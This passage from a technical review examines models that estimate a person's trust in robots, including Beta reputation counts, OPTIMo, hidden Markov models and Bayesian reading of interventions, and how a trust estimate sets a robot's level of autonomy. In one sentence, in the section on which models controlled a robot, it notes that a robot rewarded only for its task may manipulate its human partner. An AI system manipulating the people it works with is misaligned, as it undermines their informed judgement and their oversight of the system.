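The carry-over also determines how long past events affect trust. At 0.92, about half of an event's effect remains after eight trials and a fifth after twenty. Mangalindan and Srivastava modelled people's engagement with the ball game in the same way and found a carry-over of only 0.19, so engagement, unlike trust, depended almost entirely on the current trial.

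Dekarske, Kong and Joshi tested whether a model with memory predicts trust better than one without. In their experiment, 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found, and its colour showed the percentage. It moved in neat rows, at random or straight to the targets. For one group, the percentage reported changed from trial to trial while the search strategy stayed the same for 21 trials at a time, and for the other group this was reversed.

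The researchers compared a regression that used only the agent's current share with a time-series model that added past changes in trust and past prediction errors. The table gives the typical error of each on a trust scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Share changes every trial | Share changes every 21 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without memory | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time-series model fitted to the same group | 0.067 | 0.048 |
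| Time-series model fitted to the other group | 0.094 | 0.067 |

Adding memory to the models reduced their error by about a third for the first group and a quarter for the second, but most of this gain disappeared when Dekarske and colleagues applied a model fitted to one group to the other. Everyone in a group saw the same agents in the same order, so a time-series model could learn that order in addition to how people's trust changes. The researchers attribute some of the fitted memory terms to cycles in the study design.

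The errors also look smaller than they would for one person. They must refer to each group's average rating, because the regression's standard errors imply that individual ratings differed from the average for each share by about 0.3. A household robot has to estimate one person's trust, which is much harder.

### Counting good and bad experiences

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted a model with three properties that earlier experiments had suggested. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, call them continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Continuity means present trust depends on earlier trust, and stabilisation means trust settles as a person gains experience with the same robot. Linear models have continuity, but each new event of a given kind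 has the same effect on trust however many came before.

Guo and Yang's model keeps two running counts, α for good experience and β for bad. After each task:

- if the robot succeeds, α rises by a success weight, wˢ
- if the robot fails, β rises by a failure weight, wᶠ

The expected trust is α/(α + β), the good count divided by the total. The two counts also define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each level of trust from 0 to 1 is. Counts of 6 and 4 give the same expected trust as counts of 60 and 40, 0.6, but the larger counts reduce the standard deviation from about 0.15 to 0.05.

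Each person has four parameters: the two weights and the starting values of α and β. A high starting α describes someone who already has a good opinion of robots, and a large sum of the two starting values describes someone whose opinion is hard to change. The method starts with the parameter values that fit earlier users, then looks for values that are plausible given those and make the new person's ratings as probable as possible. It refits the parameters after each new rating. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* instead presents linear models for an individual, a cluster of similar people and the whole population, so a robot can use a more general model for someone new.

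Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones by joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones raised an alarm when they detected a threat, and their detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers treated the other 38 people as the earlier users, fitted the model to the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest.

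| Model | Average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Guo and Yang's Beta model | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo, which treats trust as a hidden state | 0.139 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OPTIMo, which can also learn from a person's interventions, because Guo and Yang removed the behavioural inputs from both rival models so that all three would use only the drones' performance. They also did not report results for a baseline that assumes trust stays at the last rating, which might be hard to beat once trust has settled.

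More frequent ratings reduced the error more than a longer initial run of ratings did. With a rating every second trial, the error fell to 0.059, and with one every 25 trials, it rose to 0.085. Lengthening the initial run from 5 to 40 trials reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. This suggests that a household robot would benefit more from asking for a rating occasionally than from asking for many on the first day.

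The model fit some people better than others. Some participants' trust kept fluctuating, and a few distrusted the drones throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) later used the same model to sort people into three types based on patterns like these.

### Why trust settles down

Suppose the counts of good and bad experience both start at 1, each success adds 1 to the first, and each failure adds 3 to the second. After 5 successes, the counts are 6 and 1, and expected trust is 6/7, or 0.86. A failure then raises the count of bad experience to 4, and trust drops to 6/10, or 0.60. If the failure instead comes after 50 successes, when the counts are 51 and 1, trust drops only from 0.98 to 51/55, or 0.93.

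The Beta model is a proportional rule whose steps shrink as the total count α + β grows. A success moves expected trust towards 1 by a fraction wˢ/(α + β + wˢ) of the remaining distance, and a failure moves it towards 0 by a fraction wᶠ/(α + β + wᶠ). With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and the weights above, trust gradually settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A proportional rule with a 3-to-1 penalty has the same resting point, but trust keeps fluctuating around it.

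This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the same outcome changed trust more early in a task than late. It also makes lost trust slow to return. In the example, one failure quadruples the count of bad experience, so the count of good experience must also quadruple to restore trust to its previous level. That takes 18 successes if the failure came after 5 successes, and 153 if it came after 50.

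Guo and Yang state that their model assumes the robot's ability stays constant. If the household robot's gripper wears out after a year of good service, thousands of old successes will keep the trust estimate high while the person's trust may be falling sharply. One remedy is to discount old evidence by shrinking the counts a little before adding each new event. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) does this for networked devices that rate one another's behaviour. The next table applies this discount to the worked example, except to the starting values of 1.

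| Share of old evidence kept at each event | Failure after 5 successes | Failure after 50 successes | Failure after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 → 0.60 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.999 → 0.996 |
| 98% | 0.85 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.84 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.71 | 0.92 → 0.71 |

If the model keeps 90% of the weight of past evidence at each new event, its estimate depends mainly on about the last ten events, so a failure lowers it about as much after a thousand successes as after fifty. Discounting therefore weakens the stabilising effect of accumulated experience, and heavy discounting makes the Beta model behave much like the proportional rule.

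How much a designer should discount older experience depends on how people forget, which the drone study can't show. Its participants completed all 100 trials in about an hour, with drones whose reliability never changed. These are the conditions in which counting all experience equally should work best.

### Updating the estimate during a task

In Guo and Yang's model, each task either succeeds or fails, and trust changes only when the task ends. Guo and colleagues allow partial success. They score performance p from 0 to 1, then add wˢp to the good count and wᶠ(1 − p) to the bad count. If wˢ is 1 and wᶠ is 3, a task done 80% well adds 0.8 to the good count and 0.6 to the bad count, which would lower a person's trust if it had been 0.86.

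*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* updates the counts at each of 20 steps within a task. The participant first guided a robot arm by hand to show how to carry a tile past an obstacle. The software learned from these demonstrations to score every movement from −1 to 1. A score above a fitted threshold counts as a small success, and any other score counts as a small failure.

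The formula multiplies the success weight by the score, but it multiplies the failure weight by an exponential of the score's size. With the fitted weights of 3.79 and 4.54, a success scored at 0.5 adds about 1.9 to the good count, and a failure scored at −0.5 adds about 7.5 to the bad count. The failure therefore counts about four times as much as the success, so the ratio of 1.2 between the weights is poor evidence that people weigh failures and successes almost equally. The formula also includes a discount factor, but as published it can't make old evidence count less, because each count starts from its full previous value and adds discounted earlier values.

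The researchers compared this step-by-step version with Guo and Yang's model in five final tests. Its error averaged 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for Guo and Yang's. Guo and Yang's model was more accurate in the first two tests, and the step-by-step version was more accurate in the other three, when trust was lowest. All the data came from one participant, a 25-year-old with technical experience of working with robots. The participant rated trust only at the end of each task, so the ratings can't show whether trust changed during a task in the way the model estimated. In the first test, for example, the estimate fell below 10% halfway through the task and recovered to 21% by the end.

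### Trust before the first meeting

People have some trust in a robot before they use it. The psychologists Hoff and Bashir distinguish dispositional trust, a general tendency to trust; situational trust, which depends on the setting and the task; and learned trust, which comes from experience with the system. *The Architecture of Trust* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025) turns these three layers into a model. Questionnaires measure dispositional and situational trust before the interaction, and their average is the starting value. Trust then moves a quarter of the way towards the value of each new experience. If someone scores 0.6 for disposition and 0.8 for situation, trust starts at 0.7, and an experience worth 0.9 raises it to 0.75. After four updates, the starting value still has a weight of 32%.

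The unusual part is the measure of experience, which combines the robot's performance, the person's choice to follow or override its advice, the risk at that moment and the person's discomfort with uncertainty. Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, use the same formula and treat each override as a sign that the person expected the robot to fail. By these definitions, a single piece of advice contributes the following:

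| What the person does | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 1 | 1 |
| Follows wrong advice | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides correct advice | −1 | 0 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 0 | 1 |

The bottom right entry is odd. If the robot gives bad advice when the stakes are high and the person catches the mistake, the model rates the experience as highly as one where the advice was correct. One would expect that person to trust the robot less.

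Alzahrani and Ahmad tested the model with 25 people who played a card-matching game over four sessions. NAO, a small humanoid robot, gave them advice that was right about 80% of the time. Average modelled trust rose from 0.68 to 0.74, while the trust that participants reported stayed at about 0.68 in all four sessions. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that questionnaires may miss subtle changes. But the formula could also produce this rise regardless of what participants felt. Someone who followed all the advice of a robot that is right 80% of the time would have an average experience of 0.8. With one update per session, their modelled trust would rise from 0.68 to 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75, very close to the averages in the study.

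The statistical support is weak too. Reported trust and session number together explained 15.7% of the variation in modelled trust, and the correlation between modelled and reported trust was only 0.23. Alzahrani and colleagues obtained a much higher correlation, 0.85, with 45 people playing a bluffing game. That would mean modelled trust accounts for about 72% of the variation in reported trust, but another analysis in the same paper gives 6.3%, and the two figures can't both be right for the same scores. Modelled trust was also at least 0.16 below reported trust in every session, an error large enough to affect a robot that compares the estimate with a threshold.

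### Which of these models controlled a robot

Most of these models have been used only to describe trust, not to change how a machine behaves. Lee and Moray's plant did not adjust to its operators, the drones did not respond to Guo and Yang's estimates, and NAO gave scripted advice. The search agent and the tile-carrying arm did not respond to trust either.

Guo and colleagues used their Beta model to plan a robot's actions, but only in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with a simulated partner. They gave the robot an extra reward for gaining trust, because a robot rewarded only for its task may manipulate its partner to get a better result.

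Mangalindan and Srivastava are the exception, since they tested a trust-based controller with people, though the robot was simulated. The controller estimated trust from interruptions and from performance in the ball game, without asking for ratings, and planned five trials ahead. The robot always collected items by itself when the path was clear. When an obstacle was in the way, it asked for help if engagement with the ball game was low, or if trust was below a threshold that fell as engagement rose.

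Trust mattered because of the scoring. The team earned 3 points for a successful attempt, lost 4 for a failed one, and got nothing if the person interrupted. The robot succeeded with 75% of blocked items, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help was worth 1 point. If we ignore the ball game and later trials, the robot should ask for help whenever the person is less than 80% likely to let it carry on.

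Five people worked with this robot and with one that always tried by itself, for 30 trials each. With the trust-based controller, the median score was 65.75 rather than 57, and the total number of interruptions was 16 rather than 23. These results are encouraging but hard to attribute to trust, because any robot that sometimes asks for help should face fewer interruptions. A person can't interrupt an attempt that the robot never makes. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that asked for help equally often without estimating trust.

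## How can a robot infer trust from what people do?

Most of the models in the previous section predict trust from its causes, mainly how well the robot performs. A robot can also infer trust from its effects, such as whether people step in, switch it off or leave it alone. It then has to consider what else could have caused the same behaviour.

### Different reasons for the same intervention

Suppose the household robot reaches for a wine glass and the person puts a hand on its arm to stop it. The person may distrust the robot, but they may also want to keep using the glass, have time to wash it themselves, believe they are better at washing glasses, or have noticed that the gripper is about to slip. A slipping gripper is evidence about the robot's competence, and even someone who trusts the robot would have stepped in.

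Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, studied people who supervised a robot as it followed roads, coastlines and other boundaries. These supervisors sometimes took over to correct a mistake and sometimes to steer the robot towards a new target. Xu found no significant loss of trust when the target changed, so a model that treated every takeover as a loss of trust would have been wrong in those cases.

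People's spare attention also affects whether they interrupt a robot. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment, people supervised a shelf-picking robot while playing a ball game, and the chance of an interruption depended on both their trust and their engagement with the game. The table applies the experiment's fitted formula to attempts with an obstacle in the way, with trust and engagement each on a scale from 0 to 10.

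| | Trust of 3 | Trust of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement of 4 | 62% interrupt | 43% interrupt |
| Engagement of 8 | 25% interrupt | 13% interrupt |

A trusting person with attention to spare is more likely to interrupt than a distrustful person who is busy. The formula comes from only 11 people, but a comparison with the same group's earlier study also suggests that people interrupt more when they have attention to spare. They interrupted 17.3% of the time when they had no second task and 9.5% when they had one.

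However, attention depends partly on trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava point out that people who distrust the robot watch it more closely and so do worse at the game. A model that attributes an interruption to low engagement may therefore overlook the distrust that caused both.

### What Bayes' rule does with an intervention

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence. The probability changes a lot if the evidence is much more likely under one explanation than under the other, and hardly at all if the evidence is about equally likely under both.

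Suppose the household robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person's trust is high. People intervene in 10% of its actions when their trust is high and in 40% when it is low. An intervention can then come about in two ways:

- trust is high and the person intervenes: 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06
- trust is low and the person intervenes: 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16

The first accounts for 0.06 of the total of 0.22, so the probability of high trust falls to 0.06/0.22 = 0.27.

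If the action looks risky, people might intervene 40% of the time when trust is high and 50% when it is low. The same calculation gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.20) = 0.55. The robot learns little from an intervention because people often intervene in risky actions even when they trust it.

Interruptions unrelated to trust weaken the evidence similarly. If the person also stops the robot during 20% of actions for reasons such as wanting coffee, the intervention rates for an ordinary action become 28% and 52%.

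| Situation | Intervention rate if trust is high / low | Probability of high trust after an intervention | After no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 10% / 40% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary action, with unrelated interruptions | 28% / 52% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Risky-looking action | 40% / 50% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column shows that leaving the robot alone is also evidence. In the first row, each action without an intervention multiplies the odds of high trust by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each intervention divides them by 4, so it takes three or four actions without an intervention to make up for one intervention. The designer no longer chooses the sizes of the increment and the penalty. They depend on how often people intervene at each level of trust, which someone has to measure.

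### OPTIMo: a running estimate for one person

The calculation above treats trust as fixed and either high or low. OPTIMo, a 2015 model that Xu's thesis describes in full, lets trust take any value from 0 to 1 and change over time. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each of 300 possible levels. Xu compared two versions of OPTIMo with other models. In the faster version, the robot updates these probabilities every three seconds as follows.

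1. It shifts each possible level of trust up or down according to the robot's performance and any recent change in it, and allows for a little random variation.
2. It works out how likely the person's behaviour would be at each level. An intervention is more likely if trust is low, if trust has just fallen or if there is an outside cause, such as a new target. A further term covers people who like to micromanage.
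3. If the person has rated their trust, or pressed a button to report that it has risen, fallen or stayed the same, the model also works out how likely that answer would be at each level.
4. It multiplies these probabilities together and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is the starting point for the next update.

Ten of the settings are specific to each person. To find them, the software works out the most likely course of the person's trust under the current settings, then adjusts the settings to fit that course better, and repeats.

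In Xu's fitted values for one participant, each three-second step of good performance raises trust by 0.0064 on average. The first step of a failure lowers it by 0.0118, and each further step by 0.0089. The losses are 1.4 to 1.8 times the gains, within the range found in the earlier comparison of failures and successes. If trust is steady and there is no outside cause, the probability of an intervention is over 99% at a trust of 0.80 but only about 9% at 0.85. A sudden drop of 0.004 makes an intervention almost certain, even if trust was at its maximum. Such sharp thresholds seem unlikely for a real person and may come from fitting ten settings to a few short sessions.

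OPTIMo resolves only some of the ambiguity of interventions. Its formula for interventions has no term for what the robot is doing when the person intervenes. If a trusting person steps in because the robot is plainly failing, the model can attribute this only to low trust, a drop in trust or a habit of intervening. The software also can't account for outside causes unless it has data on them. In Xu's study it had data on when the target changed, but a household robot usually won't have data on whether someone wants coffee.

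### How accurate OPTIMo was

Xu tested OPTIMo with 21 robotics researchers, mostly graduate students, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over at any time with a gamepad, but their score then grew at a tenth of the normal rate, which gave them a reason not to intervene regardless of how much they trusted the drone. The interface asked them every 5 to 10 seconds whether their trust had changed, and they rated their trust after each of ten sessions. Xu fitted the models to the first five sessions and used them to predict the ratings in the last five.

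| Model | Fitted to | Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updated once per session | Each person | 0.12 |
| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | Each person | 0.16 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model | Each person | 0.32 |
| Lee and Moray's model, with an extra performance measure | Everyone together | 0.14 |
| Xu's earlier regression model | Each person | 0.76 |
| Xu's earlier regression model, with an extra performance measure | Everyone together | 0.19 |

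OPTIMo did far better than the other models when each learned from only one person. Those models had only five ratings per person to learn from, while OPTIMo could also use interventions and many button presses. When Lee and Moray's model could learn from everyone, it was almost as accurate as the slower version of OPTIMo and slightly better than the faster one. But Lee and Moray's model used a measure of how often the boundary left the camera's view, which a robot would not normally have during use.

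The comparison also doesn't show how much OPTIMo learned from interventions, because it still received the button presses during the test sessions. These were informative by themselves. A simple running total of "gained" and "lost" presses correlated significantly with the ratings of 8 of the 21 participants, compared with 7 for OPTIMo. (Xu used a lenient threshold, at which about two would pass by chance.)

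The same study also suggests that behaviour alone may not be enough to infer trust. Participants went through each scenario twice, and their trust ratings changed significantly the second time, but their rate of intervention did not. Across sessions, people who intervened more reported lower trust, so interventions carry some information, but they may not reflect changes in trust that come with experience.

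Mangalindan and Srivastava's controller worked without ratings by using a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the person's trust and engagement. After each trial, the filter updates every guess with the linear model, then gives more weight to the guesses that best predict whether the person interrupted and how well they played. The researchers still needed ratings from the earlier group to fit the model.

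### Hidden Markov models of trust

A hidden Markov model also treats trust as something the robot can't see, but usually allows only a few levels. At each step, trust moves between levels with certain probabilities, and the current level affects what the person does. In an input-output hidden Markov model, these probabilities also depend on events, including the robot's own actions, so a designer can work out how trust is likely to change when, for example, the robot asks for help.

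*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) fitted such a model to data from 33 people, who each supervised the shelf-picking robot for 71 trials without a ball game. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts when the path was clear and 75% when there was an obstacle. With an obstacle, people intervened in 6% of attempts when the model estimated their trust as high and 57% when it estimated their trust as low. With a clear path, the figures were 0% and 3%.

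A robot might start with a 0.6 probability that a person's trust in it is high. If the person doesn't intervene when an obstacle is in the robot's way, that probability rises to 0.77. If they don't intervene when the path is clear, it rises only to 0.61, because almost nobody intervenes in that case. A household robot would therefore learn more about trust by seeing whether a person intervenes when it moves one wine glass than when it moves many mugs.

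The next table gives the probabilities that trust changes level, with the reported uncertainty in brackets.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Success, clear path | 0 (±0.09) | 0 (±0.04) |
| Failure, clear path | 0 (±0.56) | 0.71 (±0.19) |
| Request for help, clear path | 0 (±0.34) | 0 (±0.11) |
| Success, obstacle | 0.64 (±0.27) | 0 (±0.04) |
| Failure, obstacle | 0.12 (±0.30) | 0.33 (±0.07) |
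| Request for help, obstacle | 0.13 (±0.17) | 0 (±0.06) |

The estimates for people with low trust are very uncertain. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a blocked item can repair trust, but the estimate supporting this, 0.13, is smaller than its uncertainty. Low trust was probably too rare to measure well, since the estimated probability that a person starts with high trust is 0.82.

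The zeros are also risky because if a trusting person has a 0% chance of intervening on a clear path, a single accidental touch counts as proof that trust is low. After that, no number of clear-path successes could raise the estimate. Yet people intervened in only 0.6% of about 1,200 clear-path attempts, so these rates are based on roughly seven interventions. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping every probability above zero.

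The formula that Mangalindan and colleagues give for updating the estimate leaves out part of the evidence. A full update first uses Bayes' rule to ask what the person's behaviour reveals about their trust beforehand, and then applies the probabilities in the table. The published formula skips the first step and counts an intervention as a bad experience, just like a failure. For a blocked item and a starting probability of 0.82, the results are:

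| Event | Published formula | Full update |
|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot continue and it fails | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Person intervenes | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The full update separates the two cases because someone who let the robot continue probably trusted it, at least until it failed.

Mangalindan and colleagues tested whether their model's hidden state represents trust by comparing it with trust ratings from 0 to 10, which they had not used to fit the model. The median probability of high trust rose with the rating, and they conclude that the hidden state and the ratings are equivalent in structure. But their fitted curve is almost flat at the top, rising only from 0.86 at a rating of 6 to 0.88 at 10. The model can therefore help identify people with unusually low trust, but it hardly distinguishes moderate from complete trust. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the lowest part of the curve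 is untested.

### When people doubt their own ability

A person might keep using a robot they distrust because they don't think they could do better. Lee and Moray's influential hypothesis is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and otherwise do the task themselves. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) tested a less rigid idea, that trust and self-confidence influence each other and together affect reliance.

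One study used data from 340 people who played an online game, steering a penguin past six obstacles with a mouse. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only changed how sensitive the penguin was to the mouse. After each round, they rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence. The model has two levels of trust and two of self-confidence, and transitions between levels depend on the assistant's setting and on whether the player's collisions and time had gone up or down.

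| Chance of switching the assistant on | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | About 50% | 89% |

In this model, a person's choice is strong evidence about their trust if they are confident, but almost no evidence if they are not. For example, if the probability of high trust is 0.6, it drops to 0.15 when a confident player switches the assistant off, but stays close to 0.6 when an unconfident player does the same.

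Williams and colleagues scored how well the model separates cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model scored 0.72 for predicting reliance, while the difference between reported trust and reported self-confidence scored 0.58. The model scored 0.69 for separating high from low reported trust. However, these scores may be too high because they come from the same 340 people whose data were used to fit the model. The researchers found no sign of serious overfitting in a separate check on held-out data, but they did not report these scores for that check.

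The left-hand column of the table has a more basic problem. Williams and colleagues fitted the model without the trust ratings and labelled its hidden states afterwards, assuming that people with high trust rely on the assistant more. When self-confidence is low, both states have almost the same chance of reliance, so there is little basis for deciding which one is "high trust". The column also does not match the players' own ratings. Players who reported high trust usually switched the assistant on, including those with low self-confidence.

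The transitions add to the doubt. With the least sensitive mouse setting, a player in the state of low trust and low self-confidence has a 99.8% chance of moving to high trust, whether the player does better on both measures or worse on both. Williams and colleagues suggest that players credit the assistant for improvements and blame themselves for setbacks. The two states may also not represent trust at all for unconfident players. Other work, including Lee's plant experiment, provides good evidence that self-confidence affects reliance, but the 50% figures need confirmation from a model that also uses trust ratings.

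### Asking for ratings only when something changes

Asking people to rate their trust would settle many of these doubts, but asking too often can make their answers less reliable. Some of Xu's participants struggled not to press "gained" or "lost" hastily when prompted, and OPTIMo includes an error term for these mistakes.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* proposes event-triggered sampling, which calls for a new report only when a value has moved far enough from the last one reported. With a threshold of 5 points, a slow rise in trust from 60 to 72 out of 100 would produce reports at 65 and 70, and steady trust would produce none. This fits the finding of Dekarske and colleagues that people moved a trust slider after only about a quarter of a robot's actions. The same idea can apply to the robot's status updates and to the person's commands.

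The robot needs a model to estimate trust between reports. The researchers used a linear model that switches between two sets of values, depending on whether the robots are doing better or worse than expected. They fitted it to data from 51 people who did subtractions while supervising a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could report a rise or fall in trust, and each report moved the recorded level by 5 percentage points. Each participant completed one session for fitting the model and one for testing it.

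The fitted models fell into three clusters. About 59% of participants responded at similar speeds to good and bad performance, 33% lost trust faster than they gained it, and 8% did the opposite. For those who lost trust faster, the pull towards the resting level of trust was about four times as strong during poor performance as during good performance. A model that assumes the same negativity bias for everyone would therefore fit many people badly.

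Individual models did not always predict the test session best, apparently because they had learned quirks of the first session. For two of the clusters, the shared model's largest error was smaller than the largest error of the individual models. This is weak evidence that clusters work better, because it compares the worst case in a small group (only about four people in the smallest cluster) with the worst case among everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone unusual.

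The study does not show that event-triggered reports reduce the burden, because the simulation paused for a report if a participant had not given one for 45 seconds. The researchers also sorted people into clusters using a model of each person, so a robot would still need a quick way to tell which cluster a new user belongs to.

### The cost in data

All these methods need people to supply data before the robot can interpret behaviour.

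| Model | Data for fitting | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo | Five sessions per person, with five ratings and frequent button presses | 10 per person |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | 71 trials from each of 33 people | 17 |
| Williams and colleagues | 10 rounds from each of 340 people, with self-confidence ratings | 152 |
| *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* | One session per person, with a report at least every 45 seconds | 6 for trust, per person or group |

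Adding levels of trust to a model quickly increases the data it needs. With three levels instead of two, Mangalindan and colleagues would have had to estimate 44 values instead of 17, and the additional level might have been as rare as low trust already was. They give the need for data as one reason most models of this kind have only two levels.

A model fitted to many people takes less work to apply to each new user, but it assumes that the new user's behaviour means the same as everyone else's. Pooling data also hides differences between people. In Xu's data, trust ratings depended strongly on the person, even after accounting for interventions.

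### When the assumed link is wrong

Suppose the household robot uses the intervention rates from the first example, 10% when trust is high and 40% when it is low. Its new owner trusts it completely but enjoys cooking and takes over for 40% of its actions. After ten actions with four interventions, the robot's estimated probability of high trust falls from 0.6 to 0.06. More data makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. With these rates, it will eventually conclude that anyone who intervenes in more than about 23% of actions has low trust, whatever their reasons.

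A robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether an owner who often takes over has low trust in it or trusts it but likes to be hands-on. A few trust ratings could reveal the difference. If the owner reports a trust of 9 out of 10 but keeps taking over, a model fitted to each user can learn that this person's interventions are weak evidence about their trust. The ratings can be useful even if they are somewhat inaccurate, as long as they aren't wrong for the same reason as the inference from behaviour.

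A robot can also overestimate trust, and this mistake is easier to miss because nobody complains. If the owner spends the morning in another room, ten actions without an intervention raise the robot's estimated probability of high trust from 0.6 to 0.99, although the owner saw none of them. A robot should count the absence of an intervention as evidence of trust only if the person was watching and could have intervened.

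## How does a trust estimate set the level of autonomy?

The household robot needs a separate rule to turn a trust estimate, such as 0.7, into a decision about whether to clear a mug or ask first. The obvious rule is to let the robot do more without asking as the estimate rises. Under other rules, the robot also tries to restore trust when it is low, or plans its actions by considering how each will affect the person's trust later.

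### Thresholds and flicker

A designer can divide the trust scale into ranges and give each range a level of autonomy. The household robot might wait for commands when trust is below 0.3, propose actions from 0.3 to 0.8, act unless vetoed from 0.8 to 0.95, and act and report above that.

When the trust estimate is near a boundary between autonomy levels, each approval or rejection can push it across. The robot can then ask about the first mug, take the second without asking and ask about the third. Separate thresholds for rising and falling trust prevent this. The household robot could move up from level 2 to level 3 when the estimate reaches 0.8, but move back down only when it falls below 0.6. Engineers call this hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every minute.

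The table follows the robot through a run of feedback, with the increment of 0.05 and penalty of 0.20 used earlier.

| Feedback | Trust estimate | Level with one threshold (0.8) | Level with two thresholds (0.8 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Two approvals | 0.85 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejection | 0.65 | 2 | 3 |
| Three approvals | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejection | 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| Approval | 0.65 | 2 | 3 |
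| Rejection | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |

With one threshold, the robot changes level four times. With two, it changes twice.

The right gap between the thresholds depends on how far a single event moves the estimate. Here, a robot that has just reached 0.8 can take one rejection and stay at level 3. If the lower threshold were 0.65, that rejection would drop it below level 3 again. The proportional rule with d = 0.3 would need a wider gap, because one rejection lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.56.

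A drawback of hysteresis is that the level no longer depends on the estimate alone. At 0.7, the robot asks for approval from a person whose trust estimate rose to that value, but acts alone for a person whose estimate fell to it. The robot also keeps acting alone for someone whose trust really has dropped to 0.65. A wider gap between the thresholds makes the level steadier but makes the robot slower to respond to real changes in trust.

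Thresholds also ignore the uncertainty in the estimate. Li and Zhang suggest that in safety-critical settings a robot could use a cautious summary of its trust distribution instead of the average. In a Beta model, for example, the robot could subtract one standard deviation from the average. Counts of 17 good and 3 bad experiences give an average of 0.85 but a cautious value of 0.77, so the household robot would stay at level 2. Counts of 170 and 30 give the same average but a cautious value of 0.82, which is enough for level 3.

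### Blending the person's control with the robot's

When a person and a robot steer the same vehicle, autonomy need not move in steps. In its simplest form, blended control takes a weighted average of the two commands:

combined command = T × robot's command + (1 − T) × person's command

where T is the trust estimate. If the robot steers 10 degrees left, the person steers 30 degrees left and T is 0.7, the vehicle turns 16 degrees left.

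Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017), in *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, scaled manual and autonomous control by a function of the operator's estimated trust in the robot. The robot also estimated how far it could rely on the operator, and this estimate set the strength of the forces that the operator felt through the controls. In an experiment with 30 people, this strategy raised task performance by 12.8% and lowered workload by 10.7%, compared with allocating autonomy manually. Operators also trusted it 10.1% more than a method that allocated autonomy optimally, and they were more satisfied with it than with either alternative.

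*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) compares gradual and abrupt changes more directly. Its trust-based method, which continuously varies a mobile robot's degree of automation, reduced operators' workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9% compared with binary switching of control. Binary switching is the simplest use of thresholds, though, so a system with several levels and some hysteresis might have done better.

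Blending the person's and the robot's commands can be dangerous because the average of two sensible commands can be a bad one. If the person steers left around a tree and the robot steers right, weighting them equally sends the vehicle into the tree. Many household tasks, such as clearing a mug, can't be blended at all because partly completing the action isn't useful.

### When matching keeps trust low

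A robot's autonomy also affects how much people trust it, although matching assumes that trust comes first and autonomy follows. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking* (2024), people guided a robot along a path by remote control. When the robot had more autonomy, they followed the path more accurately and trusted the robot more, even though they had less control. They trusted it less when they struggled to stay on the path.

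Setting a robot's autonomy equal to a person's trust can hold the robot back. Suppose that a capable robot's autonomy ranges from 0 to 1, and that a person's trust settles at 0.1 + 0.8 × autonomy. With autonomy fixed at 0.9, trust would settle at 0.82. If the robot always set its autonomy equal to trust, both would settle at 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible because a household robot with too little autonomy to clear a mug unasked can't show that it would have picked the right one.

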